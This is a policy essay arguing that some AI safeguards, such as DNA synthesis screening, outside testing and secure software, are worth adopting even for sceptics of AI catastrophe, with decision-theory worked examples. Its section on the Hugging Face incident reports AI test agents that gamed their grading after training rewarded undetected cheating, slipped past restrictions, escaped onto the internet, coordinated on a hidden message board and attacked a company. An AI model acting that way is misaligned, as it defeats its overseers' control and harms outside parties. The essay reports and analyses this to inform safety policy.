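# The no-regret argument for AI safeguards: why people who doubt AI catastrophe may still accept precautions

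## What is in dispute and what a no-regret argument claims

Some researchers, executives and officials think artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, while others think the danger is remote or imaginary. People who make the no-regret argument look for safeguards that are worth having whichever side is right. Both sides could adopt any such safeguards without first resolving their disagreement.

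The screening of synthetic DNA shows how this can work. Laboratories order custom-made DNA online from specialist manufacturers. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack writes that his company, Ansa Biotechnologies, and others like it compare each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, they look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

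Someone who fears AI-made pathogens has reason to want this check because an attacker who gets knowledge from an AI system still needs the physical material. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped to organise a June 2026 open letter about this worry, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The signatories write that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, and that a lack of know-how may hold attackers back less than it has so far. They also grant that the evidence about present-day threats is "genuinely mixed".

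People who think the fears about AI are overblown can still support nucleic acid screening, because the case for it predates AI chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus chemically, and describes private developers writing screening software by the mid-2000s. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* of unintentional as well as deliberate misuse, and accidents can happen without AI. The letter's signatories write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". The list of signatories supports this fairly well, since it includes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First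 Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies, and that defences against existing bioterrorism will also work against bioterrorism assisted by AI.

The agreement has not yet produced a general rule. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who takes federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, and two bipartisan bills are still before Congress. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum partly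 to a rare combination of security concerns in both parties and support from industry. Gammack writes that screening costs money and delays some orders, and that a supplier that skips it may win the sale. A firm that already screens therefore gains from a binding rule whatever its managers think about AI. This self-interest helps the alliance, but it is also a reason to give the firm's support slightly less weight.

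### What the two sides disagree about

The feared catastrophes are of two kinds. Catastrophic misuse means people using AI to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Loss of control means AI systems acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot stop or reverse. Loss of control means much more than "going rogue", the newspapers' phrase, which *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) explains as an AI agent taking action beyond the task it was given. Agents went rogue in this sense several times in 2026, but people stopped them.

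A safeguard is any technical or legal measure meant to prevent or limit catastrophic harm from AI. A precaution is a safeguard that people adopt before anyone has shown the harm to be likely. A sceptic here is someone who doubts that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Sceptics' reasons for doubt vary widely.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development and warned, as Veiga reports, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) presents Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist,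 as a critic who thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and the biggest danger is control of AI by a few.

Many sceptics doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe by itself but accept that people could use it to cause one. In *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, two long-standing advocates of technological progress give little credence to the idea that AI may soon act on motives of its own. (The title refers to the habit of quoting a personal probability of doom.) But they think that governments, criminals and other groups can do terrible damage with AI as a tool, and they expect the necessary interventions to be less sweeping than either camp supposes. An advocate of DNA screening doesn't need the no-regret argument to persuade sceptics like these, because they already believe in the danger that screening addresses.

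### What "no regret" means

The phrase "no-regrets" was used in climate policy before it was applied to AI. In the 1990s, governments were arguing over how much to spend on cutting greenhouse gases while the damage from warming was still uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defined no-regrets measures in a footnote to its 1995 *Summary for Policymakers*. They are measures whose benefits, such as lower energy costs and less local pollution, equal or exceed their cost to society, "excluding the benefits of climate change mitigation". The panel also called them "measures worth doing anyway". Its main example was energy efficiency, which can save money even if the climate never warms. The panel found agreement that efficiency gains of perhaps 10 to 30 per cent above the existing trend were possible over two to three decades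 at no net cost or at a profit.

In the AI case, a no-regret measure is one whose benefits exceed its costs even if the feared catastrophe was never possible. If C is the cost of the measure, B the benefits that arrive in any case, and D the further benefit if the danger is real, then the strict test is B > C. The test does not include D, so it does not depend on anyone's estimate of the danger, which is why the argument appeals to people who have to persuade a sceptic.

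People often use "no regret" loosely to mean cheap enough not to mind. Such a measure is better called low-regret. Its ordinary benefits (B) fall somewhat short of its cost (C), but if the danger is real, it brings a further benefit (D) far larger than the shortfall. For example, a rule that costs $10 million a year (the figures are invented) is a no-regret measure if it prevents $12 million a year of ordinary fraud and accidents. If it prevents only $9 million and the sceptic is right about AI, it loses $1 million a year. That may be a small sum, but the sceptic would have to accept that the danger might be real to justify paying it.

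The choice of which danger to exclude from the calculation matters as much as the arithmetic. The IPCC excluded the benefits of a cooler climate and kept everything else. For DNA screening, the equivalent is to exclude whatever AI adds to the risk of an engineered pathogen and keep the risk from people working without it. Someone who thinks biological attack is a fantasy would have to exclude nearly everything except accidents and the traceability of orders. Screening can therefore be a no-regret measure for a sceptic about AI but not for a sceptic about bioterrorism. Even for the sceptic about AI, the case is incomplete. The FAI letter calls screening one of the "least disruptive" biosecurity measures available, which addresses only C. Screening is a strong candidate, but someone still has to estimate B.

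Climate economists had difficulties with the term "no regret" that also affect anyone who borrows it. In *No Regrets Options*, a section of its 2001 assessment, the IPCC acknowledged that costing studies had used the concept in different ways and had in most cases left out some of the costs, including those of putting a policy into effect. A measure can look free only because those costs are missing. The IPCC also mentioned a broader sense, which the climate literature had not taken up, in which a no-regret policy is one that, in hindsight, does not rule out even better outcomes. This sense deserves more attention than it got, because decision theorists define regret as the gap between the result of the option chosen and the result of the best option for the way the world turned out. A rule can pay for itself and still leave some regret if it locks a country into a clumsy system when a better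 one was available.

Economists also ask of every such measure why nobody has adopted it already if it pays for itself. The IPCC answered that no-regrets options can exist only where markets or institutions work badly and a policy can correct the failure for less than the correction is worth. Models that assumed an efficient economy showed no such options because the assumption ruled them out. For DNA screening, a reasonable explanation is that the supplier bears the cost of the check while the public gets most of the benefit, and the customer can go to a cheaper supplier. Advocates of any other safeguard should be able to identify the failure just as precisely.

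By 2025 the phrase was also being used, more loosely, in writing about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to three of the four groups into which they sort policies for making society more resilient, because these "will help regardless of the future of AI". The policies include early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. A policy can help without being worth its cost, however, and they give no estimate of costs. In March of that year Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used "no regret" in his newsletter, *Import AI 405*, to describe a few measures he had been advocating, including independent testing of AI systems and better security at the companies that build the most advanced ones. He was uncertain about when powerful AI would arrive, and wrote that the measures are useful whether it comes in 2030, 2035 or 2040. That range leaves out the possibility that it never arrives,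 so a sceptic who expects that outcome would need a separate argument to accept his list.

### Three arguments that resemble it

People often mistake a no-regret argument for one of three other arguments, and advocates switch to those without noticing. A sceptic would have to believe quite different things to accept each one. Suppose a safeguard again costs $10 million a year, but its ordinary benefits are worth only $4 million. The no-regret argument then fails, and the remaining $6 million a year needs some other justification.

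The no-regret argument differs from the precautionary principle, which an advocate of safeguards might also use. In the best-known wording of the principle, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. The principle concerns the burden of proof. To accept it as a reason for AI safeguards, a sceptic must agree that the threat is serious enough to count and that doubt about it favours acting. A sceptic who regards AI takeover as science fiction will agree to neither. The IPCC separated the two ideas from the beginning, listing the precautionary principle among the reasons for going beyond no-regret measures. A measure can still be a precaution, in the sense that it is taken before danger is proven, without relying on the principle for its justification.

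Insurance is the more familiar comparison. A householder who pays for fire cover and never has a fire loses the premiums but seldom regrets paying them. On this view the $6 million is a premium. If the safeguard would prevent a loss of $60 billion, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that it will be needed is enough to justify the cost, and people who particularly dislike large losses might pay for it at a smaller chance. But this argument requires the sceptic to accept a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a sound way to produce one. Insurers can price car cover because they have records of many accidents, but no such record exists for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious objection to the insurance argument, but it does not affect the strict no-regret argument, which uses no probability of catastrophe.

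The last of the three is a wager in the manner of Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God the better bet. If the loss is a billion times larger, say because it includes all the people who might ever have lived, a chance of one in ten trillion justifies the same $6 million. The sceptic has to accept only that the probability is above zero, but also has to accept a much more demanding claim about method, that a large enough loss may outweigh any degree of unlikelihood. Most people balk at that, with reason, because the same kind of calculation would justify a safeguard at a thousand times the price. It would also justify opposite policies, since a ban on powerful open models has some tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe and, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such limits can make the risks worse, some tiny chance of causing one. They remark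 that cost-benefit analysis with infinities in it tends to end in absurdity.

A sceptic can accept the no-regret argument without any belief about AI catastrophe, but has to agree that the everyday problem is real, that the measure reduces it, and that someone has counted all the measure's downsides. People can check these claims, and sometimes they will turn out to be false.

### The steps of the case

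An advocate of the no-regret argument has to start by finding out what the sceptic doubts, since a person who doubts that AI will escape human control may already accept that people could misuse it. The advocate then estimates the measure's drawbacks and the benefits it would bring if the danger is unreal. If the drawbacks are greater, the advocate works out how likely catastrophe would have to be to justify the measure. The available safeguards can then be sorted by whether they help under both views of AI, counting all their drawbacks, including delay, lost sales and lost freedom. Those with large drawbacks that only a real danger could justify can wait for a stated sign of that danger, with a promise to act if it appears. The advocate also has to get agreement on the measure from people who will still disagree about the reasons, and answer objections from sceptics and from those who think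 such measures far too weak. Finally, the advocate should state beforehand what result would show that the precaution was not worthwhile, and later check for that result.

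## Finding out what a sceptic doubts

An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe has several steps, and a sceptic needs to reject only one of them. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the argument about human extinction to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A sceptic who rejects either premise expects humanity to survive, but their reason depends on which one they reject.

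An advocate of safeguards needs a finer division than that, because a sceptic may doubt any of five things: that AI systems are or will soon be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that capability turns quickly into harm, that AI systems will act against people without human direction, that anyone can estimate the probability of catastrophe, or that the remedies work. A sceptic can hold either of the last two doubts and still accept the argument in outline. Each doubt weakens the case for some safeguards but not others, so an advocate who rebuts a doubt the sceptic doesn't hold may get no closer to agreement.

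### Five doubts and what they leave standing

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, doubts AI's present capabilities. In a September 2026 column for GZERO Media, he wrote that no AI system is yet better than most people at most tasks, and that he did not believe a "godlike computer" was about to wipe anyone out. But he also expects AI to do real damage, and mentions hackers exploiting ageing code and cases of misuse that Anthropic had just disclosed, including Iran's use of the company's AI to attack American ships. He wants an independent international body that would do for AI what central banks do for the financial system, which is a bigger safeguard than many worried people ask for. These views are consistent because the two dangers require different levels of capability. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that stories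 in which AI escapes control typically assume a system with general abilities at or above human level, while misuse and accidents don't require one. Bremmer's doubt therefore weakens the case for slowing AI development to avoid superintelligence, but not the case for guarding against misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known sceptics of the idea that AI capability quickly turns into harm. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute classes AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming anything like a separate species. They give a more concrete example in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that most cybercriminals use simple methods and find it harder to make money from a break-in than to break in. An AI system that finds more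 ways in does not remove that main difficulty. This doubt is a reason to put safeguards where the harm would happen, such as more secure software and defences against biological attack. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for hacking, which AI agents can carry out by themselves, and want urgent action there. They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking and trusted companies too much to take basic precautions.

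The essay in Breakthrough Journal is the clearest recent statement of the doubt that AI will act against people on its own. Its two writers see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment (behaviour at odds with what people want) in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They call the concept of misalignment incoherent because critics apply it both to a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an order not to hack. They favour measures against misuse, and they also approve of testing. They compare alarming test results to the failures of a prototype aircraft, which engineers push to its limits to learn what safeguards the finished product needs.

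However, people could lose control of an AI even if it has no motives. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, recalls the worm released in 1988 by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student. It spread far better than he had intended, and within a day it had infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. So a sceptic who finds talk of machine intentions silly can still want strong containment.

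Some people doubt the probability estimates more than the danger. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability is a poor way to express uncertainty that comes mostly from ignorance. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Someone who agrees with them may be very worried or hardly worried at all. Besides strict no-regret measures, that person may support measures that reduce the ignorance, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting incidents.

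Doubt about remedies is the easiest to overlook, because a sceptic who has it may agree with the advocate about everything else. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a conservative commentary on a hacking incident at OpenAI, objects to expanding government authority in response but asks whether the people in charge will answer for what happened, which leaves room for liability law. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, thinks AI is dangerous in the way physics and biology are, perhaps more so, but rejects a ban in favour of the methods people use to manage risks from other sciences. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt a technical remedy. They would put additional money into control (restrictions outside the AI system) ahead of alignment (changing the system itself so that it is less inclined to do harm). A different remedy may persuade these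 people, but more evidence of danger will not.

### Protection that society neglects anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor have also made an argument that suits the no-regret case unusually well. In another essay in AI as Normal Technology, published in October 2026, they left out superintelligence and still concluded that policymakers drastically underinvest in protecting society. They strongly disagree with warnings of extinction and think them counterproductive, but say the people who issue them are right about this underinvestment.

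Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is pandemics. In a 2019 report they cite, experts convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. The experts estimated that adequate preparedness would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. COVID-19 arrived within months. Narayanan and Kapoor add that at least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made specific recommendations since the 2009 influenza pandemic, but that governments never carried out most of them and, even after COVID-19, funded only a fraction of what was needed. They blame voters, who reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preparation.

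If the cost applied to all of the world's roughly eight billion people, it would come to between $8 billion and $16 billion a year. Even at the higher figure, a century of preparedness would cost about $1.6 trillion, while 5 per cent of the world economy in 2019 was more than $4 trillion. So the spending looks worthwhile if it would prevent even half the economic damage of one such pandemic in a hundred years, without counting the deaths. The figures don't include how much damage the preparations would prevent, and an advocate would need to estimate that to call the preparations a no-regret measure.

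Narayanan and Kapoor think the neglect is worse in cybersecurity, where experts are not used to modelling catastrophes. Market pressures keep losses from everyday attacks manageable, but markets price rare disasters badly. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has warned that losses could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb, and by 2022 it did not cover severe state-backed attacks. Five years ago, Narayanan was already telling his Princeton students that cascading failures could bring down essentially the whole internet for a long time. So although he and Kapoor find Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet somewhat hyperbolic, they don't think it is obviously impossible, and they want security researchers to study it.

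An advocate should not assume that a sceptic who accepts some precautions will accept others. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI amplifies existing risks, and they object to treating AI-assisted bioterrorism as a problem to solve by changing the models. Their argument supports spending on disease surveillance and secure software. A sceptic can accept this argument and still oppose, for example, a law that requires companies to test models before release.

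### Research on where the disagreement lies

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran an experiment to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI. The experiment, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, involved 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with strong records of accurate prediction. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

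Hardly anyone changed their mind. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had given AI risk since GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

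The researchers also asked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would most change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of danger would change their views, and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

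Most of the disagreement was about timing and what powerful AI would do. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people's thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median was 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 for the concerned). The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. But the sceptics still saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, not far from the concerned group's 40 per cent.

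The sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent is easy to misread because existential catastrophe meant only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would not have counted. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. A sceptic like that can support a safeguard without raising their estimate. But these 11 people had spent weeks thinking about AI risk, and advocates should not expect a typical sceptical legislator to resemble them.

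Neither camp has a better forecasting record so far. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts from an earlier contest with 169 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing panel of scientists, executives, economists and forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts and superforecasters who answered in April and May 2026 expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier. A sceptic's published opinion from 2025 may therefore be out of date, so it is better to ask again. In a later round, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, FRI asked separately about a catastrophe that kills more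 than 10 per cent of humanity, the same catastrophe with AI as its direct cause, a smaller AI disaster, and losses from cybercrime. An advocate can also ask about each risk separately, because a person who dismisses the largest disaster may take the smaller ones seriously.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those in the other saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Yet 77 per cent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent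 agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. For example, 63 per cent of the experts knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Familiarity with that idea had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, and this may be partly because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also gave each participant a short passage to read, and the passages on AI danger produced no clear change of opinion.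 FRI's sceptics, who had a median of 80 hours to become familiar with the arguments, did not change their minds either. Field's sample is also limited, since only about 10 per cent of the people he contacted replied. Even so, advocates probably should not rely on a reading list to persuade sceptics.

### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was roughly the sort of demonstration that FRI's sceptics had said would matter. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their September essay in AI as Normal Technology that the agents were trying to find out how the test was being graded, and they describe two very different reactions to the incident.

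People in AI safety mostly saw the incident as a failure of alignment. They expect agents to learn to hide their reasoning, and such incidents to become more common and more damaging as agents improve. Security practitioners mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions, and there is considerable evidence of neglect. Townhall, drawing on an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that OpenAI had deliberately disabled certain safety restrictions for the test, and that engineers noticed a model exploiting a weakness and let it continue. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, writes that OpenAI had spotted warning signs months earlier but not acted on them. She complains that a popular account of agents forming "civilizations" drew attention away from these human failures.

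Poor security let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. According to an article in Breakthrough Journal, training had rewarded cheating that nobody detected, and the testers then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets. This explanation is plausible and doesn't require the agents to have a will of their own, but it will not reassure anyone who worries about alignment, because it describes a company unintentionally training its systems to break rules. Townhall's remark that the supposed army was one model run 1,200 times is not very reassuring either, because by Olson's summary the agents collaborated on a hidden message board and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

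Some sceptics have taken the incident seriously without changing their view of the larger danger. In *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), a columnist with a background in software is still unpersuaded by many of the doom scenarios. He was disturbed that the models had found ways around restrictions their developers expected to hold, and that they had needed neither consciousness nor a plan for world domination to do it.

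Both readings support several of the same precautions. Whether the agents were dangerous or the security was bad, a company should isolate the systems it tests, monitor them continuously, and have someone ready to stop a test that goes wrong. The case for outside checks is nearly as strong. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial in the Korea Times, attributes the recent incidents largely to flaws in oversight and engineering, but still recommends independent audits, confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, clearer liability, and better protection of critical infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor would make companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how the companies are organised. They believe that known methods of control would have prevented this incident, but that those methods will not contain more capable agents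 unless companies and governments invest in better ones.

The two readings conflict over the pace of development. Someone who sees an alignment crisis has a reason to slow down until researchers understand the behaviour, but someone who sees negligence may want OpenAI to fix its security and carry on. An advocate who says the incident proves development must slow will therefore lose the support of people who would have agreed to better isolation and outside audits.

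### Questions that reveal the doubt

A few questions will usually show which doubt a person holds. They work best when the advocate has a particular safeguard in mind.

- *If you became convinced that the danger was real, would you support this measure?* This is worth asking early. A person who says no doubts the remedy, and the conversation should turn to what else might work.
- *If AI never got any better than it is today, what would still worry you?* A sceptic about future capability may well mention hacking or biological weapons, and then the two sides have a danger in common.
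- *Suppose an AI system knew as much as the best virologists. What would stop someone from using it to cause a disaster?* People who doubt that capability turns quickly into harm will have an answer, and the answer often points to a safeguard. Anyone who says that the attacker would still have to get hold of the DNA has given a reason to screen DNA orders.
- *Are you more worried about the person using the AI system or about the system itself?* If the person finds the second idea absurd, ask whether a program with no motives could still spread further than its makers intended, as Morris's worm did.
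- *How strong is the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?* Lohn recommends asking both. Someone who answers "weak" to each doubts the estimates and has not ruled out the danger.
- *What would you have to see to change your mind?* The time to ask is before the next incident. After the Hugging Face hack, people on both sides found it easy to fit the facts to what they already believed.

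## Calculating when a precaution pays

Once an advocate knows what a sceptic doubts, the two of them can check whether the doubt changes the decision. Sometimes it doesn't, because the same safeguard is the better choice whether the sceptic is right or wrong. In other cases, they can do a short calculation to find how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the safeguard to be worth its cost.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government has three options. It can do nothing, adopt a shared package of modest safeguards (such as DNA screening, more secure software and outside testing), or impose strict limits on AI development. If AI proves catastrophic and the government has done nothing, the country loses $1,000 billion a year. The package costs $2 billion a year, brings $3 billion in ordinary benefits such as less fraud and fewer accidents, and would cut the catastrophic loss by 20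 per cent. Strict limits cost $100 billion a year, mostly in lost growth, and would cut the catastrophic loss by 70 per cent. The table shows the resulting losses in billions of dollars a year, with gains shown as negative numbers.

| Option | Loss if AI is ordinary | Loss if AI is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 |
| Shared package | −1 | 799 |
| Strict limits | 100 | 400 |

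The package beats doing nothing in both columns, by $1 billion if AI is ordinary and by $201 billion if it is catastrophic. Everyone should therefore prefer it to inaction, whether they are certain that AI is harmless, certain of disaster, or somewhere in between, and nobody has to estimate a probability. Decision theorists call this dominance, and it is the strict no-regret argument in numerical form.

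But the package dominates only inaction, not strict limits, which would save a further $399 billion if AI is catastrophic. Two people can therefore agree that the package is better than nothing and still disagree about whether it is enough.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the sceptic disputes the ordinary benefits, and a recount puts them at $1 billion instead of $3 billion. The package then loses $1 billion a year if AI is ordinary, and the loss if AI is catastrophic rises to $801 billion. The package is now a low-regret measure, so the two sides must consider how likely catastrophe is.

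Let p be the probability that AI is catastrophic. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 1,000p, and the package has an expected loss of (1 − p) + 801p. The two are equal when 200p = 1, so p is 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200. This is the break-even probability, above which a precaution is worth taking. The general formula is p = (C − B) / D, where C is the cost, B is the ordinary benefits and D is the further benefit if the danger is real. Here, that gives (2 − 1) / 200.

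Calculating the break-even probability first means that nobody has to say exactly how likely a catastrophe is. A person who puts it at 2 per cent and a person who puts it at 30 per cent are both above 0.5 per cent, so they can both support the package. But the result depends heavily on how well the package works, so doubts about its effectiveness can weaken the case as much as doubts about the danger. If the package cut the catastrophic loss by 1 per cent instead of 20 per cent, D would fall from 200 to 10 and the break-even probability would rise to 10 per cent.

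Strict limits pay only at a much higher probability of catastrophe. A precaution should always be compared with the next best option, which here is the original package. Compared with that package, strict limits cost an extra $101 billion if AI is ordinary and save $399 billion if it is catastrophic, so they pay only when p is above 101 / 500, or 20.2 per cent. Comparing them with doing nothing would give a threshold of 14.3 per cent, which is too low because it credits strict limits with protection that the package would provide for far less money.

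### Why "least regret" leads somewhere else

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule, known as minimax regret, for people who have no probabilities. They work out each option's regret (the gap from the best available result) in each column, then choose the option whose worst regret is smallest. The rule is easy to confuse with the no-regret argument because it uses no probabilities. With the original package, the regrets in billions of dollars a year are as follows.

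| Option | Regret if AI is ordinary | Regret if AI is catastrophic | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 600 | 600 |
| Shared package | 0 | 399 | 399 |
| Strict limits | 101 | 0 | 101 |

Anyone who follows Savage's rule will choose strict limits. An advocate who shifts from "no regret" to "least regret" has therefore moved from a package that costs $2 billion a year to limits that cost $100 billion. A sceptic has good reason to object. Someone who weighed the outcomes by probability would prefer strict limits to the package only if the chance of catastrophe were above 20.2 per cent, so following the rule amounts to acting as if the chance were that high.

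An older rule, minimax, is more cautious still. It means choosing the option with the smallest worst loss, regardless of regret. According to lecture notes from cemmap, a London research centre for economic statistics, Savage called minimax "ultra-pessimistic" and complained that it could leave people acting as if they knew nothing, however much relevant evidence they gathered. He insisted that minimax regret did not share this pessimism. In the example both rules lead to strict limits, but minimax would justify limits costing up to $499 billion a year, compared with $249 billion under minimax regret.

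The minimax regret choice also depends on which options are on the list. The cemmap notes record that Herman Chernoff objected to this in 1954, because adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the others comes out best. Suppose a crash programme to speed up AI would gain $350 billion if AI is ordinary and lose $1,300 billion if it is catastrophic. The programme's worst regret is $900 billion, too high for the rule to choose it. But adding it to the list raises the worst regret of strict limits to $450 billion, because the country would miss out on the programme's gain as well as paying for the limits. The package's worst regret stays at $399 billion, which is now the lowest, so the rule selects the package.

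This becomes a problem when options expire. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, point out that it is unclear whether expired options belong on the list. If it is too late for the crash programme, a government should choose the package if it still counts the programme as an option and strict limits if it doesn't, even though the facts about AI are the same in both cases.

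The choice of worst case matters as much. If the catastrophe would cost $400 billion a year instead of $1 trillion, the package has a worst regret of $99 billion and beats strict limits. If it would cost $10 trillion a year, a follower of the rule would accept strict limits at almost any price below $2.5 trillion a year. Anyone can produce a result like this by imagining a bigger disaster, however unlikely, so the rule has much the same weakness as Pascal's wager. An advocate who uses it should at least show the results for several lists of options and several sizes of catastrophe.

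### The value of keeping options open

The table assumes that a government never revises its decision. In practice officials learn as they go and can tighten or relax rules. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out how much this flexibility is worth when one of the choices is irreversible. They were thinking about the natural environment. If a developer clears an old forest and people later find that they valued it, nobody can put it back, but a government that leaves the forest standing can still allow the clearing next year. The irreversible choice is therefore justified only if its expected benefits exceed those of the alternative by an extra amount, which economists call option value.

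Publishing an AI model's trained parameters is irreversible in the same way, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose the government in the example has adopted the original package and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is catastrophic. Research will show within a year whether it is, in time for the government to act. A company wants to publish a powerful model, which would make strict limits impossible.

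If the company doesn't publish, the government can keep the package if the news is good and impose strict limits if it is bad. The expected loss in later years is then 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 400, or $39.1 billion a year. If the company publishes, the government has to stay with the package whatever it learns, and the expected loss is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 799, or $79 billion a year. The difference of $39.9 billion a year is the value of keeping strict limits available, so publishing is worthwhile only if it brings more than that. Imposing strict limits immediately would be worse than either, with an expected loss of $130 billion.

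The option's value depends on the probability of catastrophe and on learning the truth in time. If the research would catch the danger only half the time, the option is worth half as much. At a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, it is worth only about $0.4 billion a year. Option value is therefore a good reason for people who are unsure about the danger to delay irreversible steps, but the option is worth nothing to a sceptic who is sure that AI is ordinary.

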